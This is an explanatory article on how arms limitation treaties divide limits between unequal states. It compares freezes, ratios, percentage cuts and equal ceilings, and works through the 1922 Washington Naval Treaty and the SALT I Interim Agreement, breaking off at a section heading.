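# Equal Ceilings and Frozen Asymmetries in Arms Limitation

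## The problem of dividing a limit between unequal parties

In arms limitation, states agree to cap the number, size or type of weapons they hold. Many agreements limit the number of warships, tanks or missile launchers, so the parties need a rule for how many each may have. If two states have identical forces, almost any rule gives them the same figure, but states seldom do. When one state is ahead, the rule determines whether the agreement preserves, shrinks or eliminates its lead, and which side must scrap weapons or may build more.

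Arms limits based on what each state needs are hard to set because need does not yield a number. President Woodrow Wilson proposed something like this standard in January 1918, in the fourth of his Fourteen Points on the peace after the First World War. National armaments were to be reduced "to the lowest point consistent with domestic safety", in the wording that American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* quotes. Under such a standard, a state with long coasts and distant possessions will name a high figure, its rival will call the figure a pretext, and somebody would have to judge whose interests deserve protecting. Governments would not discuss that question. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Armament Limitation* observed in 1934 that they seemed to have agreed tacitly that national sovereignty excluded the justice of their conflicting aims from discussion. Negotiators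 can count existing arms, however, so the usual rules either tie each state's limit to a count of what it already has or deliberately ignore that count and give every state the same limit.

### Four rules and two states

Suppose state A has 1,000 missile launchers and state B has 600. A leads by 400, and the ratio is 5:3. These two counts are the baseline from which the parties work out their limits. They cover the forces that exist on a chosen date, counted by a chosen rule. Each party's limit, the largest quantity the treaty lets it hold, is called its ceiling.

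A freeze sets each party's ceiling at its own baseline. A ratio rule sets the ceilings in a fixed proportion, at whatever level the parties choose. An equal percentage cut takes the same fraction off each baseline. An equal ceiling gives both parties the same limit, whatever each holds now. These rules give the following ceilings for A and B.

| Rule | A's ceiling | B's ceiling | Who scraps, who may build | Difference | Ratio |
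|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1,000 | 600 | Nobody does either | 400 | 5:3 |
| 5:3 ratio at a lower level | 500 | 300 | A scraps 500, B scraps 300 | 200 | 5:3 |
| 20 per cent cut by each | 800 | 480 | A scraps 200, B scraps 120 | 320 | 5:3 |
| Equal ceilings at 600 | 600 | 600 | A scraps 400 | 0 | 1:1 |
| Equal ceilings at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | B may build 400 | 0, if B builds them all | 1:1, if B builds them all |
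| Equal ceilings at 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | A may build 200, B may build 600 | 0, if both build to the limit | 1:1, if both build to the limit |

A freeze preserves any existing inequality, although it looks neutral because nobody has to do anything. When a treaty limits each party to what it has, or to a fixed share of it, the inequality it preserves is a frozen asymmetry. Whether this makes matters worse for the weaker side is debatable. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, rejected the argument that a treaty only recognises a gap that exists anyway. In Senate testimony on the 1972 agreements, in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) argued that a legislature that formally consents to an unfavourable balance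 goes well beyond recognising it, because it is "giving it our stamp of approval", and that other governments will draw their conclusions. This political claim is hard to test, but it explains why a state may refuse to accept by treaty a position that it has tolerated for years.

A 20 percent cut takes A from 1,000 launchers to 800 and B from 600 to 480. The ratio stays at 5:3 because both numbers shrink by the same factor, while the difference falls from 400 to 320. If each side instead scraps 200 launchers, they end up at 800 and 400, so the difference stays at 400 and the ratio rises to 2:1. "Equal sacrifice" can therefore mean an equal percentage or an equal number. Under the percentage cut, A can correctly complain that it is scrapping 200 launchers to B's 120, and B can correctly complain that A still outnumbers it five to three.

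Whether the ratio or the difference between two forces should matter depends on what the weapons are for. In a crude model of a surprise attack, each launcher holds one warhead and each warhead destroys one launcher. At today's levels, A could use 600 warheads to destroy B's launchers and keep 400 in reserve. After both sides halved their forces, A would use 300 and keep 200. B has nothing left in either case, but A's reserve, which equals the difference between the two forces, is half the size. The difference is therefore the relevant measure for a planner worried about what remains after an attack, and proportional cuts reduce it while leaving the ratio unchanged.

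The ratio rule and the percentage cut can produce the same limits. Reducing to 500 and 300 under the ratio rule is the same as a 50 per cent cut. The ratio rule is more flexible because the parties can bargain over the proportion. If B negotiates a ratio of 10:7 and A accepts a limit of 500, B gets 350 instead of 300.

The effect of an equal ceiling depends on where it is set. At 600, A does all the scrapping, while at 1,000 A scraps nothing and B may build 400 launchers. A ceiling of 800, the average of the two baselines, keeps the permitted total at today's 1,600, because A scraps 200 launchers and B may build 200. Any higher common ceiling permits more launchers than exist now, with a total of 2,000 at a ceiling of 1,000 and 2,400 at a ceiling of 1,200. A ceiling above the average is always tempting, because A must scrap launchers under any equal ceiling below 1,000.

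Headroom is the gap between a party's ceiling and what it actually holds. The party may lawfully build within it but need not plan to. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, the United States was entitled to 4,006 tanks and held 846, according to figures the Arms Control Association printed in 1999. Headroom becomes a problem when one side uses it and the other cannot afford to. Under equal ceilings of 1,200, A might build up from 1,000 to the limit while B stays at 600. The difference would then grow from 400 to 600 and the ratio from 5:3 to 2:1. Equal ceilings give both sides equal rights, but their forces become equal only if the weaker side builds or the ceiling is low enough that the stronger side has to come down to it.

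### Compared with what?

So far neither state has been adding launchers. Suppose instead that B builds 100 a year while A builds none. Without a treaty, B would match A after four years and have 1,100 launchers after five.

A five-year freeze at 1,000 launchers for A and 600 for B changes nothing compared with today's forces. Compared with the forecast, it leaves B with 500 fewer launchers and gives A a lead of 400 instead of a deficit of 100. An equal ceiling of 1,000 lets B add 400 launchers to its present force. Compared with the forecast, it is a mild restraint, because B would have to stop building in the fourth year, 100 launchers short of its forecast total. Only the ceiling of 1,200 restrains neither side by either comparison, since B would still be below it when the treaty expired.

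In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to unequal limits on their long-range missiles, with the Soviet Union allowed more launchers, and the White House had to defend the disputed result. The National Security Archive's *Special SALT Briefing Notes*, a set of secret White House talking points from that May, told officials to compare the deal "not with an ideal agreement" but with the situation the country would face without one. According to the notes' estimates, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones in five years without the agreement, which limited it to 62.

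Van Cleave thought this was the wrong comparison. He would have measured the terms against the balance that existed when the talks began in November 1969, and against what the United States had then expected to get. He also disputed the forecast itself. The administration's case before the Senate rested on a forecast that, without the agreement, the Soviet Union would add 1,000 land-based missiles and have more than 90 submarines within five years. But in its reports of the previous two years, the Defense Department had described the construction of land-based launchers as coming to a stop, and its submarine figures, extended at eight boats a year, implied a total of 66 to 69. With the limit set at 62, the agreement would prevent 28 submarines if the forecast were 90, but only four if it were 66.

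The White House notes expressed uncertainty about the land-based missiles: "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers." They added that for five years the Soviets now could not do so without breaking the agreement. Insurance against a possible buildup is a fair point in the agreement's favour, but a weaker one than halting a buildup in progress.

A forecast also needs an assumption about the other side. If A would have answered B's programme by building 100 launchers a year of its own, then after five years without a treaty the two would have 1,500 and 1,100, and A's lead would still be 400. The freeze would have kept each side from building 500 launchers without changing the gap. Van Cleave also objected that the gloomy projection assumed the United States would do nothing, although the President had spoken of spending an additional $15 billion a year if there were no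 agreement. According to the National Security Archive notes, however, the country was in no position to race in numbers of offensive missiles before 1978. If so, the assumption that it would stand still was realistic for those five years, at least in launcher numbers.

The forecast is the right comparison for a government deciding whether to sign, because the alternative to signing is the future without the treaty, not the present. But a forecast is much easier to manipulate than a count of existing forces. Anyone can roughly check the count, whereas the forecast comes from officials who may want the treaty to pass or fail. It is useful to have both figures and to know whether the forecast was made before the treaty.

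When two sides negotiate a freeze, the one that is still building gains from delay. If A and B negotiate for two years, B will sign with 800 launchers instead of 600, unless they agree to use the day the talks opened as the baseline. According to Van Cleave, something similar happened in SALT, where a freeze in late 1969 would have preserved some American numerical advantage, while the limits of 1972 preserved a Soviet one.

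### What the parties count

So far, all of A's and B's launchers have been alike, but real states own different kinds. Understanding the historical cases requires a few weapons terms. A capital ship is a battleship or battlecruiser, the largest and most heavily gunned type of warship in the early twentieth century. The nuclear terms below follow the definitions in SALT II, the second Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, using the text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979).

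Arms negotiators of the 1970s counted missile launchers and heavy bombers together as delivery vehicles. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the mainlands of the United States and the Soviet Union. An SLBM is a ballistic missile launched from a submarine. The negotiators gave up on a general description of heavy bombers and instead listed the American B-52 and B-1, the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, and any later aircraft that could do the same job.

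MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, meaning several warheads on one missile, each of which goes to its own target. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its target, including the warheads, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. It roughly indicates how many warheads a missile could carry, or how large they could be. The later *START Treaty* (U.S. Department of State) limited throw-weight directly, to 3,600 metric tons for each side.

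MIRVs are the biggest problem for the simple example. If B puts three warheads on each of its 600 launchers and A keeps to one, B has 1,800 warheads to A's 1,000 while still trailing 5:3 in launchers. According to the National Security Archive notes, MIRVs were expected to increase the American force of Minuteman ICBMs from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without adding any launchers. The 1972 agreement did not limit this kind of growth because it covered missile launchers but not warhead numbers or bombers, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains.

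When each party leads in a different category of arms, they can agree to offsetting asymmetries, in which each tolerates the other's lead. But they have no agreed rate of exchange for deciding, for example, how many launchers a MIRV programme is worth. Geography makes the comparison harder. The United States had allies to defend across the oceans in Western Europe and Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* lists this difference among the reasons the two sides struggled to define overall equivalence. The Soviet negotiators wanted to count American tactical aircraft in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory with nuclear weapons. They did not want to count their own medium-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States. In defining which weapons were "strategic", each side was also making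 a claim about who was ahead, so they disagreed about the baseline before counting began.

Governments have nonetheless agreed on numbers in three main ways. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used a ratio, 5:5:3 in capital ships for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the aim was to stabilise the existing naval balance at lower levels. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet missile launchers at roughly the unequal numbers already in service or under construction. Later that year Congress passed the Jackson Amendment, which made equal ceilings the American demand, and SALT II eventually limited each side to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers.

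## Ratios based on existing strength: the Washington Treaty of 1922

By 1921 the three largest naval powers were planning more battleships than any of them could comfortably afford. Japan wanted eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, all less than eight years old. The United States had a 1916 programme for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Graffagna (1984), in *Images in Perspective*, describes how the country suspended work on these ships during the First World War to build destroyers against German submarines, then resumed it. Britain ended the war with 42 dreadnoughts, the modern type of battleship, and a fleet larger than those of its allies combined. But many of its ships were ageing, and if the other two countries completed their programmes, Britain could expect to have only the third-strongest navy.

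### Hughes's proposal

President Warren Harding invited Britain, Japan, France and Italy to a conference in Washington. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, chaired it and presented a complete plan on the first day, 12 November 1921. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the plan's four principles. The powers would abandon all capital ships they were building or planning. They would also scrap some of their older ones. Each navy's allowance would take account of its existing strength. Capital-ship tonnage would measure that strength, and allowances of smaller warships would follow in proportion. Tonnage here means displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, so it measures size but not age or quality.

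The plan listed the ships each country would give up. The United States would scrap 15 new ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 old ones, about 846,000 tons in all. Britain would cancel four planned battlecruisers and dispose of 19 older ships, about 583,000 tons. Japan would give up ten older ships and seven that it was building or gathering material for, about 449,000 tons, along with eight more that it had only planned. None of the three countries would begin a new capital ship for ten years. After that, according to The Spectator (1921), replacements could bring the American and British fleets to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, which the delegates often wrote as 10:10:6.

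The American government's first plan, drawn up by the General Board, the navy's panel of senior advisers, was based on what the board considered the country's "naval needs". Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, found that it would have increased the American fleet. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* recounts how Roosevelt and Admiral William Pratt then came up with the idea of using existing strength instead. Hughes defended the choice by arguing that every country is as free to compete as any other and can always find grounds for doing so. If one country could add ships because it needed them, the others would demand the same.

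The bargaining took nearly three months. The treaty of 6 February 1922 followed the plan's structure but raised its limits slightly. *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) reproduces the text.

| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 | Their tonnage | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
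| Britain | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 10 | about 217,700 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 10 | about 179,900 | 175,000 | 33% |

The ceilings applied to the replacement fleets, which the three largest powers would mostly build from 1931 onwards, so the existing fleets did not match them at once. John Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, reckoned in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his July report to his government, that the final ratio would be reached only in 1942.

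### Counting half-built ships

Hughes's definition of existing strength included "the extent of construction already effected" in unfinished ships, so a half-built battleship counted as roughly half a battleship. This mattered a great deal to the United States, which had completed only one of the 16 ships in its 1916 programme. Some of the others were between 60 and just over 80 per cent complete.

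Each fleet in late 1921 consisted roughly of the ships the treaty let the navy keep plus those the proposal listed for scrapping. The table sets American tonnage at 100 under each counting rule. The two sides disputed the status of the *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship.

| What counts | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ships, without the *Mutsu* | 136 | 100 | 62 |
| Finished ships, with the *Mutsu* | 136 | 100 | 66 |
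| The same, plus unfinished ships at half their tonnage | 104 | 100 | 59 |
| The same, plus unfinished ships at full tonnage | 86 | 100 | 55 |

These figures somewhat overstate Britain's strength, because its list of older ships included a few that it had already scrapped. The last two rows also count four British and two Japanese ships whose construction had not really begun. The pattern is still clear. Britain had over a third more finished tonnage than the United States, but would have fallen behind if all the listed ships had been completed. The two were level only if unfinished ships counted for roughly half. Japan's share fell as unfinished ships were counted more heavily, because the United States had so many more of them.

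The American experts tried several methods of their own. A cable of 29 November 1921 in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, reported that their results for Japan ranged from 45 to 60 per cent of American strength, and that they thought 50 more accurate than 60. Hughes likewise called the offer of 60 "very liberal" in a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the U.S. Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. The Japanese delegation reached a higher figure for Japan, putting the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

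Naval officers from the three countries then met to compare their calculations. On 5 December, Hughes told the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, that the officers had found no important difference in the figures but disagreed about whether ships under construction should count (U.S. Department of State, *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand*, 1921).

Whether to count unfinished ships depended on the meaning of "existing strength", which more data could not settle. Hughes said that his government could not ignore work it had already done. This was reasonable, because a battleship that is 80 per cent complete may be a year or so from joining the fleet, and scrapping it wastes money. But a hull in a shipyard cannot fight, and a government may stop paying for it before it is finished. "Existing strength" can sensibly mean either what a country will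 soon have or what it could use tomorrow, and the choice between these meanings moved Japan's share by about ten points.

### Japan's case for 70 per cent

Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the plan in principle within days. According to The Spectator, he told the conference that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. But he wanted a ratio of 10:10:7.

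The Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would be fighting close to home. According to the 1914-1918-online article, the American navy's own assessment was much the same, which is why the American delegation held out for 60. Lowering the ratio from 70 to 60 per cent increased the American fleet's advantage in size over the Japanese fleet from 43 to 67 per cent. Under the final ceilings, the difference between the two ratios came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

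Hughes refused to discuss the strategic argument. He told the ambassador that raising the ratio on "general assumptions of national needs" would mean going back to competitive building. He had some reason to suspect that the Japanese count was based on need. On 2 December Kato told Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, that experts in Tokyo had worked out the 10:10:7 ratio some time earlier. Pell quotes the minutes of that meeting in *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936. Japan had therefore decided that it needed 70 per cent before it produced a count of existing strength that came to 70.5.

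The American figure is open to the same suspicion, since 60 was the share American naval planners wanted Japan to have. It was also the highest figure any of their counting methods produced, so Hughes could fairly say that he had not manipulated the numbers against Japan. But when each side's count supports the figure its war plans call for, the count probably has little influence on which figure that side proposes.

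This disagreement became a public quarrel over the *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan listed the ship as launched but unfinished, and so marked it for scrapping. Japanese newspapers replied that the navy had already commissioned it. According to Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*, a cable of 19 November, they argued that it was in the same position as the *California*, a new battleship that the plan let the Americans keep. Kato told Hughes and Balfour that the *Mutsu* had been practically complete for months and had steamed 500 miles. He also said, at least in the minutes as quoted, that it had gone into commission two days before their meeting, which would have been after the conference opened and after the newspapers had described it as commissioned. Because the baseline was fixed in mid-November, a difference of a few weeks determined whether the 33,800-ton ship counted as existing.

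Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), a critical article by an American naval writer, reports that feeling about the *Mutsu* ran high in Japan, partly because public subscriptions had paid for much of the ship. According to the article, when Hughes gave way, Japan kept the *Mutsu* and agreed to scrap the older and smaller *Settsu*. To restore the ratio, the United States would complete two more battleships and scrap two old ones. Britain had no comparable ships under construction, so it gained the right to build two and would retire four older ones when the new ships were ready.

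As the fleets grew, the ceilings rose from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Because the 5:5:3 ratio was fixed, Japan's extra 15,000 tons meant 25,000 more for each of the others, or 65,000 tons in total. The two new British ships were also expected to be stronger than any American ship. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* of January 1923 predicted that each would carry nine 16-inch guns, against eight on the new American ships, and fire a full salvo about a fifth heavier.

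Kato gave up on 70 per cent less because of the counting than because he thought good relations with the United States protected Japan better than a few extra ships. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* quotes him as saying during the negotiations, "Avoidance of war with America through diplomatic means constitutes the essence of national defense". He also saw that the limits would shrink the American fleet as well as Japan's, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

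Japan also had a financial reason to accept the ratio. The naval writer estimated that Japan had been spending nearly half of its national revenue on the navy, while the American navy took less than a tenth of federal revenue. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had just become prime minister, wanted to spend less on arms and more on schools and infrastructure. If both countries had finished only the ships listed in Hughes's plan, Japan would have had about 55 per cent of American tonnage. Eight more planned ships would have improved its position, but Japan could hardly afford them, and the United States could easily have built more in response. Sixty per cent was therefore a decent offer compared with a race that Japan was likely to lose, even if it was poor by Japan's count of the ships afloat.

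Kato had to suppress vigorous protests from the naval officers in his delegation, and Japanese newspapers attacked the delegates for failing to insist on 70 percent.

### No new bases in the western Pacific

At the meeting of 2 December Kato asked how he was supposed to justify 60 per cent to his own people. He said it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen the fortifications of Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, because news of fortifications on American islands in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan. In return, Japan would leave some of its own islands unfortified.

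The idea of trading ships for bases was already circulating in Tokyo. In September the Taranaki Daily News' *Naval Ratio* (1921) had reported that a "well informed quarter" there thought Japan should be content with two ships to America's three, or 67 per cent. The estimate depended on what the Americans meant to do at Guam and Manila, because fortifications there would put them on practically an equal footing in the Far East.

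Hughes doubted at first that the American public would accept limits on defending its own territory. He suggested a looser arrangement in which either country could fortify after giving notice, and the other could then leave the naval treaty. He was eventually willing to consider Kato's idea, but only if Japan accepted both the American ratio and the Four-Power Treaty, under which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands.

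The result was Article XIX of the naval treaty. The three powers agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in the territories it listed, to add nothing to existing repair facilities there, and to leave coastal defences as they were. The article covered the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong, Formosa (now Taiwan) and Japan's outlying islands. It exempted Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and the main islands of Japan. It also did not cover British possessions west of 110 degrees longitude, so Britain could still build at Singapore.

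The clause mattered because a battle fleet of the 1920s could not fight far from fuel and repair yards. Guam is 3,300 miles from Hawaii but less than 1,400 from the main Japanese bases. The naval writer of 1922 estimated that without a base further west the American fleet would be useless more than about 2,000 miles beyond Hawaii, however many ships it had. Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines in a fortnight, and the Americans would need about three years to fight their way back. The article dismissed the argument over 60 or 70 per cent as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

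The terms on ships and bases created offsetting asymmetries, with a larger fleet for the United States and a stronger local position for Japan. The naval writer thought that Japan had much the better of the exchange, which seems right for the waters around Guam. But how much the United States conceded depends on what it would otherwise have built. According to the National Interest article, Hughes believed that Congress would refuse to pay for major bases at Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime. If he was right, he gave up bases that the United States would not have built anyway. The officials whose meeting Pell recorded in 1936 held much the same view. Admiral William Standley pointed out that Washington had never fortified the Philippines in 38 years of American rule, and General Stanley Embick said that the Army considered the islands indefensible.

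Historians disagree about whether Article XIX was a concession to Japan. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, write that it preserved American and British naval supremacy and that Japan bitterly opposed it. The minutes of 1921, which are better evidence, show that Kato asked for a freeze on fortifications and that Hughes hesitated. Japan did resent the ratio, but the fortifications clause was Kato's compensation for it.

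### The French and Italian shares

Hughes had left France and Italy out of his opening figures because of what he called the extraordinary effects of the war on their navies. French shipyards had spent the war making munitions for the Allied armies and had neglected warships. A ratio based strictly on existing strength would have penalised France for supplying those armies.

Negotiating later also put France at a disadvantage. In the conversation of 5 December, Jusserand told Hughes that the French delegation feared the other three powers would adopt a principle that would harm France's case when its turn came. Hughes answered that nothing under discussion went against French interests. Ten days later the three powers settled their ratio, and France had to take a figure below theirs.

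France promptly claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons each, so that its fleet would be as strong as Japan's. The claim came to 350,000 tons, twice what France eventually received, and The Spectator was unsure whether the French were serious. Italy insisted on a navy as large as France's and wanted the limit set as low as possible, according to a cable in Papers Past. Hughes appealed personally to Aristide Briand, the French premier, who accepted 1.67 on the scale that gave Britain and the United States 5.

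Existing strength does not explain the French and Italian shares. France kept about a fifth more capital-ship tonnage than Italy, and four of Italy's ten ships were small battleships of 12,600 tons. The treaty nevertheless gave them the same ceiling, as Italy had asked. Salmond told his government that neither country had to scrap anything because their fleets did not exceed the prescribed ratio. But by the treaty's own figures, the French fleet was about a quarter above its ceiling, and France had years to reduce it. The treaty also let France and Italy start replacing old ships in 1927, four years before the larger powers could begin their regular replacements.

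Briand accepted the ratio for capital ships on the condition that it not cover smaller surface warships or submarines, to which Hughes had wanted to apply it. Hughes's plan allowed 90,000 tons of submarines each for the United States and Britain and 54,000 for Japan. A French admiral replied that 90,000 tons was the minimum for any navy that wanted a submarine force at all. Albert Sarraut, another French delegate, argued that submarines were an excellent way for a country with few battleships to preserve its independence, especially after the sacrifices it had made in capital ships.

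Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When that failed, it refused any limit on the number of cruisers and destroyers it might need to hunt submarines. The treaty therefore put no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. French resentment was only part of the cause, since Britain had wanted no limit on its cruisers from the beginning. But France's low share in one type of ship gave it a good argument for refusing limits on another.

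### How neutral was the principle?

Hughes wrote to his ambassador, "We have not selected a ratio for Japan", and said that the United States had taken naval strength as it stood. He did begin from real ships and tonnages. But before the other delegations saw the plan, his government had decided to measure only capital ships, to give credit for unfinished ones, and where to draw the line between old ships to keep and old ships to scrap. Together, these decisions brought fleets that had not stood at 5:5:3 roughly to that ratio.

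Britain is the clearest case. Judged by finished ships, the treaty ceilings cut the American fleet by about 28 per cent, the Japanese by 35 and the British by 47. If the unfinished and planned ships in Hughes's lists are included at full tonnage, the cuts come to about 61 per cent for the United States, 57 for Japan and 55 for Britain. Britain gave up nearly half its existing fleet to give the Americans parity, but the three countries' sacrifices were similar when measured against the fleets they planned to have. The British government evidently preferred the second measure because it expected to lose the building race.

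For some years, American parity with Britain existed mainly in the treaty. Time's *Army Navy 5 4 3* printed an assessment that if 5 and 3 represented the fighting strengths of Britain and Japan, the United States was at about 4. The American fleet's shortcomings included too few cruisers, six battleships that still burned coal, and 13 battleships with weak underwater protection. The United States did not build up to its treaty limits until the 1930s.

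Hughes's principle still had a great advantage over the alternatives because it replaced arguments about each country's needs with a much narrower one about how to count ships. Douglas notes that each delegation at the conference expected special consideration for its situation. Britain had an empire's sea lanes to protect, the United States had two coasts, and France wanted to be able to bring troops from Africa across the Mediterranean. The argument about counting ships was partly a proxy for the one about needs, but three governments settled it in about a month.

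The principle also allowed the conference to set ceilings below existing fleets, so countries had to scrap ships. The naval writer of 1922 objected that over half of the 1,645,810 tons due for destruction consisted of ships too old, slow or weakly armed to fight in a modern battle. Some American naval authorities had wanted for years to get rid of 15 of the 17 old battleships on their own list to make the navy more efficient. The criticism is fair but incomplete. The rest of the tonnage, some 800,000 tons at most, consisted largely of new and unfinished ships that would have been among the most powerful in the world. The treaty did far more to limit the fleets of 1925 than to reduce those of 1921, and the writer conceded that it prevented further expansion.

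The ratio is harder to defend as time passes. It was based on a count of ships in November 1921, but it was to apply to fleets that would not be complete until 1942. By then the replacement schedule would have removed most of the ships in the original count. The United States kept its parity with Britain even after scrapping most of the unfinished ships that had earned it. Japan would likewise stay at 60 per cent whatever happened to its economy or shipyards.

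The conference also applied the 5:5:3 ratio to aircraft carriers, limiting the United States and Britain to 135,000 tons each and Japan to 81,000. The three navies had so few carriers in 1921 that the treaty classed all of them, built or under construction, as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age. Japan's 60 per cent share of future carrier tonnage was therefore based on a count of battleships. Japanese naval officers began to challenge the ratio openly at the London conference of 1930, and between 1934 and 1936 their government demanded equality and abandoned the treaty.

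## Freezing unequal forces: the SALT I Interim Agreement

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, set an equal ceiling on defences, letting each country defend two areas against missiles with 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement froze the launchers of long-range missiles at unequal levels for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 650 more than the United States. At Washington in 1922, by contrast, the United States had secured a share equal to the largest.

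### The articles and the Protocol

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred both countries from starting to build more fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It limited each country to the launchers it already had plus those under active construction on the day of signature, without stating a number. The article did not cover mobile launchers. The American delegation had wanted to ban them but gave up six days before the signing, and instead announced that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

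Article II barred both countries from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy missiles. Only the Soviet Union had modern heavy missiles, the SS-9s. Senator Henry Jackson, questioning Van Cleave, said they stood in 313 underground silos. The first two articles therefore held the Soviet Union at about 313 modern heavy launchers and the United States at none. The delegations never agreed on what made a missile heavy, but they did agree that neither side would increase the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent.

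Article III limited submarine launchers and modern missile submarines to those in service or under construction at signature, plus replacements for older launchers. A Protocol set thresholds of 656 submarine launchers for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union. Each new launcher above those thresholds had to replace either an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. The upper limits were 710 launchers and 44 modern submarines for the United States, and 950 launchers and 62 modern submarines for the Soviet Union.

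A country had to start dismantling the old launchers by the time the replacement submarine began its sea trials. In the letter submitting the agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that the Soviet Union would therefore have to start dismantling old launchers when its 741st submarine launcher reached sea trials.

### Why the totals did not rise

The submarine ceilings allowed the United States to build another 54 launchers and the Soviet Union another 210, but each had to replace an older one, so the totals did not change.

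| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without trade-ins | 656 | 740 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | **2,358** |
| Submarine launchers allowed with trade-ins | 710 | 950 |
| Older ICBM launchers given up to get there | 54 | 210 |
| ICBM launchers left | 1,000 | 1,408 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | **2,358** |

The 54 American launchers available for trade held the Titan, a large missile from the early 1960s. American submarines carried 16 missiles each, so building three more would have used 48 of the 54 trades. Nixon had written to Brezhnev that the United States had no plans to build the three submarines. In a taped conversation in June 1972, Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told him that this statement was information, not a commitment, and that the Navy did not want the submarines anyway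 (Department of State, *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*).

The Soviet Union had to give up ICBMs to reach 950, because the launchers on its older nuclear submarines were already among the 740 and retiring them would not have raised the total. The Protocol left a possible gap by allowing trade-ins from "older submarines" without specifying nuclear-powered ones. Missiles on old diesel submarines were outside the 740, so exchanging them for new launchers would have raised the counted total above 2,358. The Department of State letter described the exchange as limited to ICBMs and launchers on nuclear submarines, which would close the gap.

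Other totals have circulated. Adding the upper submarine ceilings to the original ICBM figures gives 1,764 for the United States and 2,568 for the Soviet Union, but this counts both the retired launchers and their replacements, inflating the Soviet lead from 648 to 804. According to the Department of State's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kissinger used 2,359 for the Soviet Union in early 1973, which is the total if 210 new submarine launchers replace 209 old ICBM launchers. Some histories start from 1,607 Soviet ICBM launchers. The totals could vary because the agreement did not state the Soviet figure, which was an American estimate. Kissinger tried to compensate for this omission by warning publicly that any serious challenge to the unwritten numbers would threaten the whole Soviet-American relationship.

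The figure of 740 is in the agreement, but it is harder to trust because two U.S. government sources imply lower numbers. The White House's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* put the Soviet submarines and missiles in service and under construction at "about the same number" as the American ones, which would mean about 656 missiles. The Defense Department's latest projection, as Van Cleave reported it, was 41 or 42 modern Soviet boats by the end of 1973. The Soviet ceilings implied 15 or so launchers per boat, which would give about 640 launchers.

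Definitions may explain part of the difference. The 740 included launchers on older nuclear submarines, and "under construction" could cover hulls that had barely been started. But if the real number was near 656, the Soviet Union could add more than 80 launchers, or five submarines, before it had to scrap anything under what both governments called a freeze. The Protocol made the written number binding, so the Soviet Union would have gained from an overcount.

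### Which side was building

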